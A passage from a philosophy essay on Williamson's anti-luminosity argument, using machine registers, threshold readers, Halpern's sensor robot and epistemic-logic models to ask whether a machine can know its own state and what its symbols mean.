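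Meeting a safety requirement does not prove that the program knows anything, since knowledge requires more than safety. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, propose a principle that would get from safety to knowledge, namely that if a subject's confidence is ideally reliable, she knows every truth she is confident of. A second version adds a justification condition, for philosophers who think knowledge also requires justification.

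Their theory also gives a reason to doubt the jump. Goldstein and Waxman define someone's confidence in a proposition as the objective chance that she relies on it in nearby possible worlds. A woman who only just feels cold does not feel cold in some nearby worlds. If she were 100% confident that she feels cold, she would be relying on a falsehood in those worlds. They conclude that an ideally reliable subject's confidence equals the chance that she feels cold in nearby worlds, which changes gradually.

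For example, suppose coldness ranges from 0 to 1, she feels cold whenever it is above 0.7, and all worlds within 0.1 of the actual one are nearby and equally likely. If her coldness is 0.71, it ranges from 0.61 to 0.81 across the nearby worlds. She feels cold in 55% of them, so her ideal confidence that she feels cold is 55%. If knowledge requires confidence above 70%, she knows that she feels cold only when her coldness is above 0.74. Between 0.70 and 0.74 she feels cold without knowing it, although her confidence is ideally reliable. Goldstein and Waxman therefore reject luminosity without using the stricter safety requirement, which they think is false in many cases.

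Whether this affects the register depends on which worlds count as nearby. If they include worlds in which the draught has already closed the door a little further, the program may be only about 50% confident that R holds 1 just after reading a 1. But by that measure, an observer who saw a fair coin land heads would be only 50% confident that it had, because in half of the nearby worlds it landed tails and she relied on that instead. Goldstein and Waxman avoid this result by explaining nearness in terms of what the subject cannot tell apart. The observer can tell heads from tails, and the program can tell 1 from 0, so no world in which it reads a 0 is near one in which it reads a 1. The program's confidence that R holds 1 then stays at 100% until R changes.

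### A voltage that falls past a threshold

The argument may still apply to a physical condition, because the program can't distinguish two voltages that give the same reading. An example is the condition that R's voltage is above 0.60 V. Suppose the reader is slightly off and returns 1 for any voltage above 0.58 V and 0 otherwise, while the program treats a 1 as meaning that the voltage is above 0.60 V. The voltage falls from 1.20 V to 0.40 V in steps of 0.001 V (1 mV). In the table, two cases count as sufficiently similar if their voltages differ by at most 5 mV.

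| Voltage | Number of cases | Above 0.60 V? | Reading | Belief that the voltage is above 0.60 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.200 to 0.606 V | 595 | Yes | 1 | True and safe |
| 0.605 to 0.601 V | 5 | Yes | 1 | True but unsafe |
| 0.600 to 0.581 V | 20 | No | 1 | False |
| 0.580 to 0.400 V | 181 | No | 0 | Absent |

The 20 false readings make the last five true ones unsafe. At 0.603 V, for example, the program correctly believes that the voltage is above 0.60 V, but it would have believed the same at 0.600 V, where this is false. Reading the register again does not help, because it returns 1 every time. So in these five cases the condition obtains, but the machine is not in a position to know that it does.

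The margin of 5 mV is arbitrary. With a margin of 1 mV, only the reading at 0.601 V is unsafe, and with 10 mV, ten readings are. But if neighbouring cases count as similar at all, at least one true reading is unsafe, so the condition is not luminous.

Here Williamson's argument works as he intended. MAR is true at every step, since the program last knows that the voltage is above 0.60 V when the voltage is 0.606 V, and the voltage is still above 0.60 V one step later. LUM is false in five cases. Srinivasan's first defence is enough to show this, because the program has the same belief on both sides of the threshold. That belief stops 20 mV too late, so this machine lacks the exact match between belief and condition that Schwarz appeals to in *Luminosity Everywhere*. Schwarz suggests that Williamson's argument fails for every condition, including that it is raining outside, because belief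 might always stop exactly where the condition stops.

If we try to repair the reader by moving its switching point to 0.62 V, every belief that the voltage is above 0.60 V is true, and safe by about 20 mV. But at 0.61 V the condition obtains and the program believes that it does not, so the condition is still not luminous. To avoid both kinds of error, the reader has to switch at exactly 0.60 V.

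Even if every reading in a series matches the register's state, some readings may be unsafe. Berker, who rejects Williamson's argument about feeling cold, accepts a similar argument about the temperature outdoors. Suppose someone going by feel stops believing that it is below a certain temperature at exactly the moment when it stops being true. Because we sense temperature inexactly, this would be luck, and in some similar case she would have gone on believing it. Likewise, if the reader switches at 0.600 V but would have switched at 0.598 V on a slightly warmer chip, then in a similar possible case the voltage is 0.599 V and the reading is wrongly 1. The reading at 0.601 V is therefore unsafe, even though it is true.

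### The reader's own switching point

Suppose the reader still switches at 0.58 V, but the condition is now that the voltage is above the reader's own switching point, wherever that is. The 20 readings from 0.600 V to 0.581 V are false if a 1 means "above 0.60 V", but true if it means "above the switching point", even though the machine is the same in both cases. If a warmer chip moves the switching point to 0.578 V, the boundary of the condition moves with it, so the readings remain true in the possible case that was a problem for the exact match. The boundary of the condition that the voltage is above 0.58 V doesn't move, so readings close to it could still be unsafe.

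The condition defined by the switching point is in effect the symbol condition, that R is in the state the reader treats as 1. Berker says that for defenders of luminosity it is no accident that careful beliefs about feeling cold match the facts. The match between the reader's response and the register's state is no accident either, because the way the reader responds to a voltage is part of what makes that voltage a 1. Srinivasan objects that philosophers generally designed constitutive accounts of self-knowledge to imply luminosity, so these accounts can't independently support it. This objection applies less to the register, because we need to refer to the reader's response to say which voltages are the same symbol, whether or not the machine knows anything.

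The relevant reader must be the one that serves the judging program. Suppose R also controls a warning lamp, whose circuit switches at 0.62 V, while the program's reader switches at 0.58 V. At 0.60 V, R is in a 1-state for the program and a 0-state for the lamp. If "R holds 1" means R is in the state that lights the lamp, the program will be wrong at every voltage between the two switching points. The condition's boundary then differs from the switching point of the program's reader, as it does for the condition of being above 0.60 V.

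A small difficulty remains at the switching point. If the reader may return either value within a narrow range, R holds no definite symbol there, and a belief that it holds 1 is untrue but perhaps not false. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel, whose view Srinivasan discusses, describes an umpire who is right about every clear pitch but sometimes calls "ball" on a pitch that is too close to call. Vogel thinks the umpire still knows in all the clear cases, because none of the nearby beliefs is false. Srinivasan thinks nearby beliefs that are merely untrue also prevent knowledge. The program can therefore know that R holds 1 in the clear cases right next to the unclear range if Vogel is right, but not if Srinivasan is right, unless the machine never reads R in that range.

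### Whether one misreading is enough

A single case in which R holds 1 but the machine is not in a position to know it would show that this condition is not luminous, but not every misreading is such a case. If R holds 0 and the reader returns 1, the condition does not obtain, so the misreading matters only if it makes true readings in similar cases unsafe. If R holds 1 and the reader returns 0, the misreading is a counterexample only if the machine could not have corrected it. A program that can read R three times and take the majority result may be in a position to know that R holds 1 even when the first reading is wrong.

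Some errors, such as those from a lasting hardware fault, would persist through any number of readings. If Williamson's claim is about all physically and psychologically feasible cases, as Weatherson takes it to be, one such error while R holds 1 refutes luminosity. But this objection does not depend on gradual change or margins for error, and it does not arise if we consider only machines in working order.

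Refuting luminosity also takes much less than refuting knowledge. A misreading in a very different case leaves the program's other beliefs safe, but one in a similar case is more troubling, even if it is extremely rare, because Williamson distinguishes a slight danger from a distant one. If any physically possible error in identical circumstances counted as close, no reading would ever be safe, and neither would any human perception, since nerve cells can misfire too. Someone who thinks we know what we see therefore needs a less demanding standard of closeness, and can't object to the register for failing the more demanding one.

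A defender of the register could also settle for less than luminosity. Reed, in *Shelter for the cognitively homeless*, argues that Williamson's argument depends on an excessively strong account of luminosity and that a weaker one escapes it. Berker suggests claiming only that a condition is *lustrous*, meaning that whenever it obtains, one is in a position to believe with justification that it does. Justified beliefs can be false, so a false belief in a nearby case does not remove the justification. At 0.601 V a person with an equally inaccurate voltmeter would not know that the voltage was above 0.60 V, but might well be justified in believing it. Berker's suggestion does not help when the reader returns 0 although R holds 1, because the machine then has no reason to believe that R holds 1.

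### Possible subjects and subjects like us

Participants in this debate disagree about whose knowledge it concerns. Berker needs only that some being could have the matched confidence in the freezon example, and does not claim that any human being has it. Weatherson leaves open whether people are like Mr Davis and objects only to Williamson's claim that we have no luminous mental states. Srinivasan thinks that appeals to merely possible creatures miss the point, because the argument is trivially compatible with possible creatures for whom feeling cold is luminous, and we should care about whether anything is luminous for us.

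Williamson's text gives some support to both sides, because his domain includes merely possible cases but his argument relies only on feasible ones. He also conjectures, without mentioning human beings, that a condition is not luminous if one can pass gradually between its obtaining and its not obtaining while considering it throughout.

If the claim is that no nontrivial condition is luminous for any possible subject, the register could refute it. The condition that R holds 1 is modally nontrivial, and one such condition is enough if the program's entries are knowledge. Berker's freezon example is weaker because it depends on denying that confidence must be safe, whereas the program's confidence meets that requirement.

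It is less clear that the register refutes Williamson's conjecture. The program considers R all morning while the door closes gradually, so in one sense it passes gradually from cases in which R holds 1 to cases in which R holds 0. But Williamson also assumes that the basis of the subject's belief changes at most slightly from one case to the next, and the program's basis is its reading, which changes completely. If "gradually" covers the basis of belief as well as the surroundings, the conjecture does not apply to the register.

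If the claim is only about subjects like us, the register does not refute it. It may even support Srinivasan's explanation that we are not luminous because our beliefs and confidence vary too little between similar cases. Only the averaging program has this limitation, and the argument works only against that program. But the register makes one of her other points less persuasive. She follows Berker in saying that physical systems are rarely discontinuous, and infers that very little is likely to be luminous for creatures like us. The first program gets its jump from ordinary circuits whose voltages change continuously, so continuity in the brain's physical states would not show that our confidence must change gradually. To show that, we would need evidence about how people's willingness to rely on "I feel cold" changes as the feeling fades.

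## Logical models in which a machine knows its own state

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have described machines as knowing things, using a definition of knowledge under which a machine always knows certain facts about its own state. The definition comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed one of the first epistemic logics in 1962.

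The basic idea is that we know something if it is true in every possible world we cannot rule out. Suppose someone glimpses a die and can tell only that it shows more than three. If it shows 5, she cannot rule out 4, 5 or 6. She therefore knows that it shows more than three, but not that it shows an odd number. In general:

*A subject knows in world w that C obtains if and only if C obtains in every world that she cannot rule out in w.*

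Worlds here correspond to Williamson's cases, and a condition is a set of worlds. The definition is an idealization, since it implies that the subject knows everything that follows from what she knows. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson accepts this and argues that if even such a subject can know something without knowing that she knows it, the rest of us can hardly expect always to know that we know. He adds that the models also apply to being in a position to know, because someone who can't discriminate between two worlds isn't in a position to know the difference.

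### Luminous conditions and connected groups

To work out exactly which conditions are luminous in such a model, we need two assumptions about ruling out. First, nobody can rule out the world she is in, so whatever she knows is true. Second, ruling out is symmetric, meaning that if she cannot rule out *v* when she is in *w*, she cannot rule out *w* when she is in *v*.

Let us say that two worlds are in the same *connected group* if we can get from one to the other in a finite number of steps, where each step goes from a world to one that the subject cannot rule out there. Then:

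*A condition is luminous if and only if it is a union of connected groups.*

In other words, a luminous condition never obtains in one part of a group and fails in another. The proof has two halves.

Suppose first that C is luminous and obtains in *w*₀, and let *w*₁ be a world that the subject cannot rule out in *w*₀. Since C is luminous, she knows in *w*₀ that C obtains. By the definition of knowledge, C obtains in *w*₁. The same reasoning shows that C obtains in any world she cannot rule out in *w*₁, and so on for any number of steps. So C obtains throughout the group.

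Suppose that C is a union of connected groups and obtains in *w*. Any world the subject cannot rule out in *w* is one step away, so it is in the same group, and C obtains there too. She therefore knows in *w* that C obtains. This is true of every world where C obtains, so C is luminous.

The first half of the proof has the same structure as Williamson's cold morning argument. If C is luminous and obtains in one world, the subject knows there that C obtains, as LUM said. By the definition of knowledge, C then also obtains in the next world, as MAR said. But MAR is no longer a separate premise, because it holds for two neighbouring cases once we decide that the subject in one cannot rule out the other. Disputes about luminosity in these models are therefore about which worlds to connect.

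If the model is symmetric and C is luminous, the absence of C is luminous too, because C is a union of connected groups and the worlds in which C fails make up the remaining groups. This is wrong for being awake, if sleepers cannot tell that they are asleep. Williamson mentions sceptical scenarios in which symmetry fails in the same way, because the victim of a deception cannot rule out being in the ordinary situation, while an ordinary person can rule out being deceived. Without symmetry, a condition is luminous if and only if no step leads from a world where it obtains to one where it doesn't, though steps in the other direction are allowed.

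### A chain of tree heights

Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* discusses Williamson's example of Mr Magoo, who looks at a tree and wonders how tall it is. His estimates can be wrong by an inch either way. In Williamson's model, each world is a height in whole inches, and Magoo cannot rule out any height within an inch of the actual one.

Suppose there are only five possible heights, and consider the condition that the tree is at most 3 inches tall:

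| Height in inches | Heights Magoo cannot rule out | At most 3? | Does he know it? | Does he know that he knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 4, 5 | No | No | No |

At 3 inches the condition obtains, but Magoo does not know that it does, because he cannot rule out 4 inches. So the condition is not luminous. The model has 32 conditions, one for each set of heights. Because one-inch steps connect all five heights, the only luminous conditions are the one that obtains at every height and the one that obtains at none, and both are modally trivial. These are also the only luminous conditions in a chain of any other length.

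If Magoo could tell 3 inches from 4, the chain would split into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. "At most 3 inches" and "at least 4 inches" would then be luminous, but "at most 2 inches" still would not be. One break in the chain is therefore enough for a nontrivial luminous condition, just as one sudden change in a program's confidence was enough to block the argument about the cold morning.

The last column of the table concerns the *KK principle*, that if one knows something, one knows that one knows it. The principle fails at 2 inches, where Magoo knows that the tree is at most 3 inches tall but can't rule out that it is exactly 3. If it were exactly 3, he would not know that it is at most 3. Williamson proves that the principle holds in a model exactly when the relation of failing to rule out is *transitive*, meaning that any world we can reach in two steps we can also reach in one. The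 relation in Magoo's chain is not transitive, since he can get from 2 inches to 4 in two steps but not in one.

Dutant finds some consequences of the chain model hard to accept. Each further level of knowledge requires another inch of margin. If the tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo knows that it is not 0 inches tall, knows that he knows this, and so on for 99 levels, but he lacks the hundredth. The model implies that any possible creature with inexact knowledge of heights would have such a limit, however well it reasoned. It also implies that Magoo can know that the tree is from 99 to 101 inches tall only if it is exactly 100, so an onlooker who learned that he knew this could work out the exact height, which Magoo himself does not know.

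### A robot that tastes coffee

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a different kind of model in 2004. A later version of the paper, *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2018), starts from the observation that people cannot taste the difference one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, but can taste the difference a thousand grains make. Halpern imagines a robot with a sweetness sensor that returns 0 for 0 to 9 grains, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on. If the sensor always worked this way, the robot could tell 9 grains from 10 but not 0 from 9.

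Real sensors are less regular, so Halpern lets the reading vary a little. If a cup contains *n* grains, the reading can be any whole number from

⌊(*n* − 4)/10⌋ to ⌊(*n* + 4)/10⌋

where ⌊*x*⌋ is the largest whole number that is not above *x*. A cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 1 or 2, for example, and a reading of 2 can come from any cup with 16 to 33 grains.

Two equally sweet cups can give readings one apart, so the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains give readings of 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports that the first and second are equally sweet, and that the second and third are, but that the first and third are not. Its reports are not transitive, although having the same reading is. Halpern concludes that people's perceptions may be transitive even when their reports about what they can distinguish are not.

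In Halpern's model, a world specifies an objective state, such as the number of grains, and the subject's own state, such as the robot's sensor reading. Sixteen grains with a reading of 1 is one world, and sixteen grains with a reading of 2 is another. The robot can rule out a world exactly when its own state there differs from its actual state. Each connected group is therefore the set of all worlds with a given reading, so the condition that the reading is 2 is luminous. It is also modally nontrivial, because the reading is 1 in some worlds.

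In an example about estimating the size of a crowd, Williamson assumes that if there are exactly *n* people, he does not know that there are not exactly *n* − 1. Halpern shows that the corresponding assumption fails for the robot. If there are 16 grains and the reading is 2, a robot that knows how its sensor works can rule out 15 grains, since 15 grains never give a reading above 1.

Halpern writes of what the robot "reports" rather than what it knows. These reports can be false, because the robot takes into account only the worlds it initially considers plausible. If it considers every world plausible, its reports are always true.

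### Heights and estimates

Dutant applies Halpern's idea to Mr Magoo. Each world now specifies the height of the tree and Magoo's estimate, which is at most an inch out. This is part of the resulting grid, with a dot for each possible world:

| Magoo's estimate | Tree is 98 | Tree is 99 | Tree is 100 | Tree is 101 | Tree is 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | | | ● | ● | ● |
| 100 | | ● | ● | ● | |
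| 99 | ● | ● | ● | | |

Magoo can rule out every world except those in his own row. So each row is a connected group, and the condition that his estimate is 100 is luminous and nontrivial. The condition that the tree is 100 inches tall holds in a column of three worlds. In each of them, Magoo can't rule out other worlds in the same row where the tree has a different height, so he never knows that it is 100 inches tall. This condition is therefore not luminous.

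No nontrivial condition that depends only on the height is luminous in this grid. Suppose such a condition were luminous and obtained at 100 inches. It would obtain when the tree was 100 inches tall and Magoo's estimate was 100, and therefore throughout the row for that estimate, including at 99 and 101 inches. Repeating this reasoning shows that the condition would obtain at every height, and so would be trivial. The same conditions on the height are therefore luminous in Williamson's chain and Dutant's grid. The models differ because conditions on the estimate can be stated only in the grid.

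The two models also come with different margins for error:

- In Williamson's chain, if the *tree* is 100 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not 99 or that it is not 101.
- In Dutant's grid, if Magoo's *estimate* is 100, he does not know that the tree is not 99 or that it is not 101.

Neither requirement is stricter in every case. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo's estimate is 99. The first requirement implies that he does not know that the tree is not 101 inches tall. The second allows him to know this, since he would never estimate 99 for a tree of 101 inches. If the tree is instead 99 inches tall and his estimate is 100, the first requirement allows him to know that the tree is not 101 inches tall, but the second does not.

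Dutant argues that in the chain model, Magoo ignores evidence about himself. Suppose the tree and his estimate are both 99. In the chain model, Magoo knows that the tree is not 101, but does not know that he knows it, because for all he knows the tree is 100, in which case he might estimate 100 and be unable to rule out 101. But if he is aware that his estimate is 99, he can rule out an estimate of 100, whatever the height of the tree. So Dutant thinks the argument that Magoo does not know that he knows works only if Magoo has no direct information about his own estimate. The choice between the models then depends on how well Magoo can tell what his estimate is, so the grid cannot be used to show that he can tell exactly.

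One could also keep the chain and change the definition of knowledge. In *Vagueness and Introspection* (2007), Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré offer a definition on which the KK principle holds even though the relation "does not rule out" is not transitive. Dutant objects that, on this definition, Magoo could not know even a cautious claim about his own margin for error, such as that it is at least a tenth of an inch.

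### Local propositions and situated automata

Halpern's way of dividing up worlds comes from the study of distributed systems, in which several computers or processes work together. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi 1986) describes such a system by the state of its environment and the *local state* of each process. A process knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the process has its current local state. The three later wrote a textbook based on this approach, *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), with Yoram Moses.

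Like Williamson's cases, the model includes times. Fagin and colleagues assess what a process knows at a particular time in a particular history of the system. A process whose local state does not include a clock may not know what time it is, because it cannot rule out other times at which its local state is the same. It also does not automatically remember anything. A process with finitely many local states cannot in general record everything that has happened to it, so it may know now that a register holds 1 and later not know that it ever did.

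A fact is *local* to a process if it depends only on that process's local state. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, define a local proposition as a union of sets of worlds that the process cannot tell apart, and say that the process "can always determine" whether such a proposition is true. Sameness of local state is transitive, so these sets are the connected groups. By the result above, the propositions local to a process are exactly the conditions luminous for it.

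We can also define knowledge in terms of local propositions, an approach that grew out of *Knowledge and the Logic of Local Propositions* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, 1998). A process knows a fact if some true local proposition entails it. When the coffee robot's reading is 2, for example, it knows that its cup contains at least 16 grains. All its inexact knowledge of the sugar therefore depends on a condition that is luminous for it.

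Whether a proposition is local depends on which part of the machine we choose as the subject. If we choose the whole machine, its local state includes its register R, so "R holds 1" is local even if the connection between R and the judging program has burned out. If we choose the program, its local state does not include R, so the proposition is local only if no state of the program can occur with both values of R. Engelhardt and colleagues study hierarchies in which one subject has all the information another has, and perhaps more, as in computer security systems with several levels of secrecy. The machine and its program form such a hierarchy, so everything local to the program is local to the machine, but not the reverse.

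In robotics, Stanley Rosenschein used a similar definition to avoid equating a machine's knowledge with its stored sentences. Under his situated-automata approach, what a machine knows depends on how its states are related to the states of its environment. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein 1985) contrasts this with the usual view, on which a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence that expresses the fact, or if such a sentence follows logically from others in its memory.

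Rosenschein and his colleague Leslie Kaelbling used this approach to design circuits. Michael Wooldridge's summary, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes Kaelbling's account of a program called RULER. A programmer tells RULER what an input means, for example that it is raining whenever bit 1 is on. The programmer also supplies general facts, for example that the ground is wet whenever it is raining and stays wet until the sun comes out. Finally, the programmer specifies what an output bit should mean, for example that the ground is wet. RULER then produces a circuit whose output has that meaning. The circuit might be little more than a switch that rain turns on and sunshine turns off. It contains no sentence about rain, and all the reasoning about wet ground took place before the circuit was built.

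Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, apply the definition even to single logic gates, which they treat as agents that pass information to one another. The usual laws of epistemic logic still hold, including the KK principle. Under this definition, an AND gate whose output is 1 knows that both its inputs were 1, and by the KK principle it also knows that it knows this.

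### Estimates of estimates

Halpern lists several reasons why the same amount of sugar might produce different readings. One is that the robot's vision system might be faulty, so that it "reads" 1 when the sensor shows 2. Halpern treats this as one more source of variation between the sugar and the robot's state. But if the robot can misread its own sensor, the sensor's value is not part of the state the robot relies on, and the condition that the sensor shows 2 is no longer luminous.

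Dutant develops this into an objection to Halpern's model. Magoo has an estimate of the tree's height, and he may also have an estimate of that estimate. Dutant uses "estimate" to mean any state that Magoo could be in only if certain facts held. It could be a judgment about his own experience, or one system's information about the state of another, in a brain or in a machine.

Suppose that these second-order estimates can also be wrong by one. The tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo estimates 100, and he correctly estimates that his estimate is 100. His first estimate rules out 98 inches, so he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall. But he might have had the same second-order estimate if his first estimate had been 99, which would not have ruled out 98. So he does not know that he knows this. He also does not know that his estimate is 100. The condition that was luminous in the grid is not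 luminous once we add a third component to each world. It becomes luminous again if Magoo's second-order estimate always matches his first, and Dutant regards Halpern's model as this special case.

We can put the register in the same form. Suppose that the judging program copies R into a memory cell, W, and that the program's local state is simply what W holds. What it knows about R depends on which combinations of R and W are possible:

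| Possible combinations | When does the program know that R holds 1? | Is "R holds 1" luminous? | Is "W holds 1" luminous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and W always match | Whenever R holds 1 | Yes | Yes |
| They match, or R holds 0 and W holds 1 | Never | No | Yes |
| They match, or R holds 1 and W holds 0 | Only when W holds 1 as well | No | Yes |

In the second row, the wire from R may be stuck at 1, so the program cannot infer R's value from a 1 in W. In the third, the wire may be stuck at 0, so whenever W holds 1, the program knows that R holds 1, but it does not know this when the wire is faulty.

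The last column contains only yeses because we defined the program's local state as what W holds, so it doesn't show how well the program reads W. If the program can misread W, we need another component for the result of that reading, and the column of yeses then belongs to that component instead of W. Whichever component we put last, the model implies that the subject knows its value exactly. The model therefore assumes an exact readout somewhere, and we can find out whether the machine has one only by examining the circuit.

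Dutant describes one way to stop adding components. From some level on, a single state might serve both as Magoo's estimate and as his estimate of that estimate, in which case the two could not differ. The memory line whose last bit is the register itself works this way, though the program still has to fetch it.

### The unmarked clock

Some philosophers have tried to defend self-knowledge of this kind by appealing to the nature of information. Robert Stalnaker defends the KK principle in *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015), and Daniel Greco has given a similar defence. Williamson reconstructs their argument using an observer who looks at a clock. Looking puts her in some state, S. Suppose that in normal conditions she can be in S only if the hour hand is in a certain region. When conditions are normal, S then carries the information that the hand is in that region, and this puts her in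 a position to know it. The KK principle is supposed to follow in three steps:

1. Necessarily, if she is in S and conditions are normal, the hand is in that region.
2. Whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. So the link in step 1 exists in every world, including all the normal worlds in which she is in S.
3. That link is what gives her knowledge of the hand. So in all those worlds she knows that the hand is in the region, and S therefore carries the information that she knows it.

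If carrying information is enough for knowledge, she knows that she knows where the hand is, at least roughly. The same reasoning would apply to a program whose local state is linked to a register.

Williamson first replies that what counts as normal can vary. It is now normal for women to vote, but when this had only just become normal, it was not yet normal for it to be normal. Similarly, conditions may be normal for the observer without its being normal that they are normal, and step 2 does not allow for this. This reply has less force against a machine with a data sheet. If "normal" means a temperature between 0 and 70 degrees and a supply voltage between two stated limits, then what is normal is the same in every world we are considering.

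His second reply depends on symmetry. The clock has one hand and no marks, and the observer's eyesight is equally good all the way round. We compare worlds that differ only in how far we have rotated everything relevant, including any bias in her eyesight. Suppose two of these worlds are one degree apart and the observer is in the same state in both. Since no position is special, she must also be in the same state in any other two worlds one degree apart, so her state is the same with the hand at 0 degrees as at 1, at 1 as at 2, and so on round the whole circle. She would therefore learn nothing by looking at the clock. The argument also works for smaller angles, on the natural assumption that if a rotation leaves her state the same, any smaller rotation does too.

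To avoid scepticism, a defender of the information-based view has to hold that the observer is in a different state in each of these worlds, however small the rotation. But her state trivially carries the information that she is in exactly that state. So the view implies that she is in a position to know her own state with unlimited precision, even though she knows the hand's position only roughly. A version of Dutant's grid for the clock with a different estimate for every position would have this feature.

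Williamson thinks this makes knowledge too easy to get. If a mechanism formed a perfectly accurate image of the clock in the observer's brain, she would still have to work out where the hand was in the image, and we could not explain how by supposing that a little person in her head looked at it. Likewise, the total state of a person's body carries exact information about her blood pressure, but she still has to measure it to know it.

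The blood pressure example applies to a machine whose register is cut off from its program. The machine's total state carries the information that R holds 1, but the parts that answer questions can't use it. The argument from symmetry is weaker against the register. A register has two states in normal operation, so a program needs only two states of its own to tell them apart. Unlimited precision about one's own state is implausible for a person looking at a clock, but engineers design digital readers to tell 1 from 0.

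Even a digital device that reads a clock hand need not satisfy Williamson's assumptions. Suppose an encoder behind the dial divides the circle into twelve fixed sectors and outputs the number of the sector that the hand is in. A movement of one degree usually leaves the output unchanged, but changes it if the hand crosses a sector boundary. Williamson says that rejecting rotational symmetry looks ad hoc. We could restore the symmetry by including worlds in which someone has turned the encoder along with the hand, but we have a good reason to leave those worlds out if we want to know what the output indicates while the encoder stays fixed in place.

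### Whether the knowledge belongs to the machine

Fagin and colleagues call their notion of knowledge "external" and say that a process cannot answer questions based on knowledge in this sense. The definition is meant to help designers reason about a system. An engineer might use it to prove that a process never deletes a file unless it knows that another process has a copy. For this purpose, the definition only has to describe correctly how the states of the system depend on one another.

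The definition certainly credits machines with knowing more than they could tell us. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so every logic gate counts as knowing all of them. Similarly, a machine with a hard-wired register always counts as knowing what the register holds, even if its program has never read it. Modally trivial conditions are always luminous in these models, which leave out Williamson's guises.

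The gap is clearer if an engineer accidentally connects R to W through an inverter, so that W holds 0 when R holds 1 and 1 when R holds 0. The program treats a 0 in W as meaning that R holds 0, so whenever R holds 1, it stores the entry "R holds 0" and gives that answer if asked. Yet W holds 0 only when R holds 1, so by the definition of Fagin and colleagues the program knows that R holds 1. A designer who knows about the inverter can work out what R holds from the program's entries, but the entries themselves are always wrong.

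To attribute the knowledge to the program, we have to look at its entries as well as the information its local state carries. At a minimum, the program should store "R holds 1" only when its local state guarantees that R holds 1, and it should use this entry to answer questions about R. A correctly wired program can meet both requirements, but the program with the inverter meets only the second. Someone who doubts that any such entry is a belief will still deny that the program knows anything. But that objection is about belief, since a program that meets both requirements can use the information that the designer's model attributes to it.

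## Whether knowing a symbol is knowing what it means

Two machines are built with the same circuits and the same program. Each has a register, R, connected to a socket on the back. In one house, the owner plugs in a sensor that writes a 1 to R when the front door is open. In another, the owner plugs in one that writes a 1 when there is smoke in the kitchen. The door is now open in the first house and there is smoke in the second, so both registers hold 1. Each program reads its register correctly and stores the same entry, P.

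P seems to mean "the door is open" in the door machine and "there is smoke" in the smoke machine. But if the two sensors have sent the same bits so far, an engineer who copied the whole memory of each machine could not tell which copy came from which house. Even if each program is in a position to know that R holds 1, it does not seem to be in a position to know which fact the 1 stands for. Both machines count the same voltage range as 1, so the problem does not come from the choice of range.

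### Content externalism

Content externalism is the view that what some states represent depends partly on their relations to their surroundings. Its best-known support is a thought experiment of Putnam's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) presents it with a man called Oscar. A distant planet, Twin Earth, is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O. Oscar has a double there who is the same as him inside, apart from the water in their bodies. Neither has studied chemistry. Yet when Oscar thinks that water is wet, he is thinking about H₂O, while his double's corresponding thought is about XYZ.

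Other people's usage can make the same kind of difference. British and American English swap the names "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who can't tell the two plants apart may be internally alike in every relevant way and still mean different plants by "chicory".

Some philosophers think that thoughts also have *narrow* content, which does not depend on the environment. On one version, narrow content is a function that takes an environment and gives the ordinary content the thought would have there. P would have the same narrow content in both machines, since the function gives "the door is open" for a house with the door sensor and "there is smoke" for a house with the smoke sensor. A program that knew this narrow content could infer that whatever its sensor detects is happening. That is true in both houses, so it does not help the program decide whether someone should close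 the door or leave the building.

### Where a state gets its content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* separates the question of what a symbol means from the question of which facts about its users give it that meaning. "P means that the door is open" answers only the first question. For a simple state like P, philosophers have mainly looked for those facts in what the state indicates or what it is for.

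Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed theories in which content depends on causal relations to things in the environment. In the simplest version, P means that the door is open because P reliably accompanies an open door. This version has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose a magnet held near the sensor also makes it write a 1. P then reliably accompanies an open door or a nearby magnet. If P means that the door is open or a magnet is near, P is true when a child holds a magnet to the closed door, and the machine has made no mistake.

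Ruth Millikan's answer relies on functions. The manufacturer designed the sensor to detect open doors, so a 1 caused by a magnet is false. In animals, natural selection takes the place of the designer. A state can have a function it usually fails to perform, just as a smoke alarm that mostly goes off because of toast is still an alarm for fires. But a function depends on history, which may leave no trace in the circuits. Two physically identical sensors could have different functions because one was designed for doors and the other for drawers.

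### Boghossian's coins

In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) argues that if relations determine content, it is hard to see how we could know what we think. He says that we normally have to infer or observe a contingent fact to know it, and neither seems to work for our own thoughts. He regards this as a paradox, not a reason to doubt that we know what we think.

Inference from behaviour happens too late to explain how you know what you are thinking. If you think that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, you know straight away that you thought it, before the thought could have affected any behaviour from which you might infer it. The idea that all knowledge of your own beliefs comes from inference also leads to a regress. On the view of justification that Boghossian describes, you are justified in inferring something from a belief only if you know that you have that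 belief, so you would have to know about one belief before you could know about any other.

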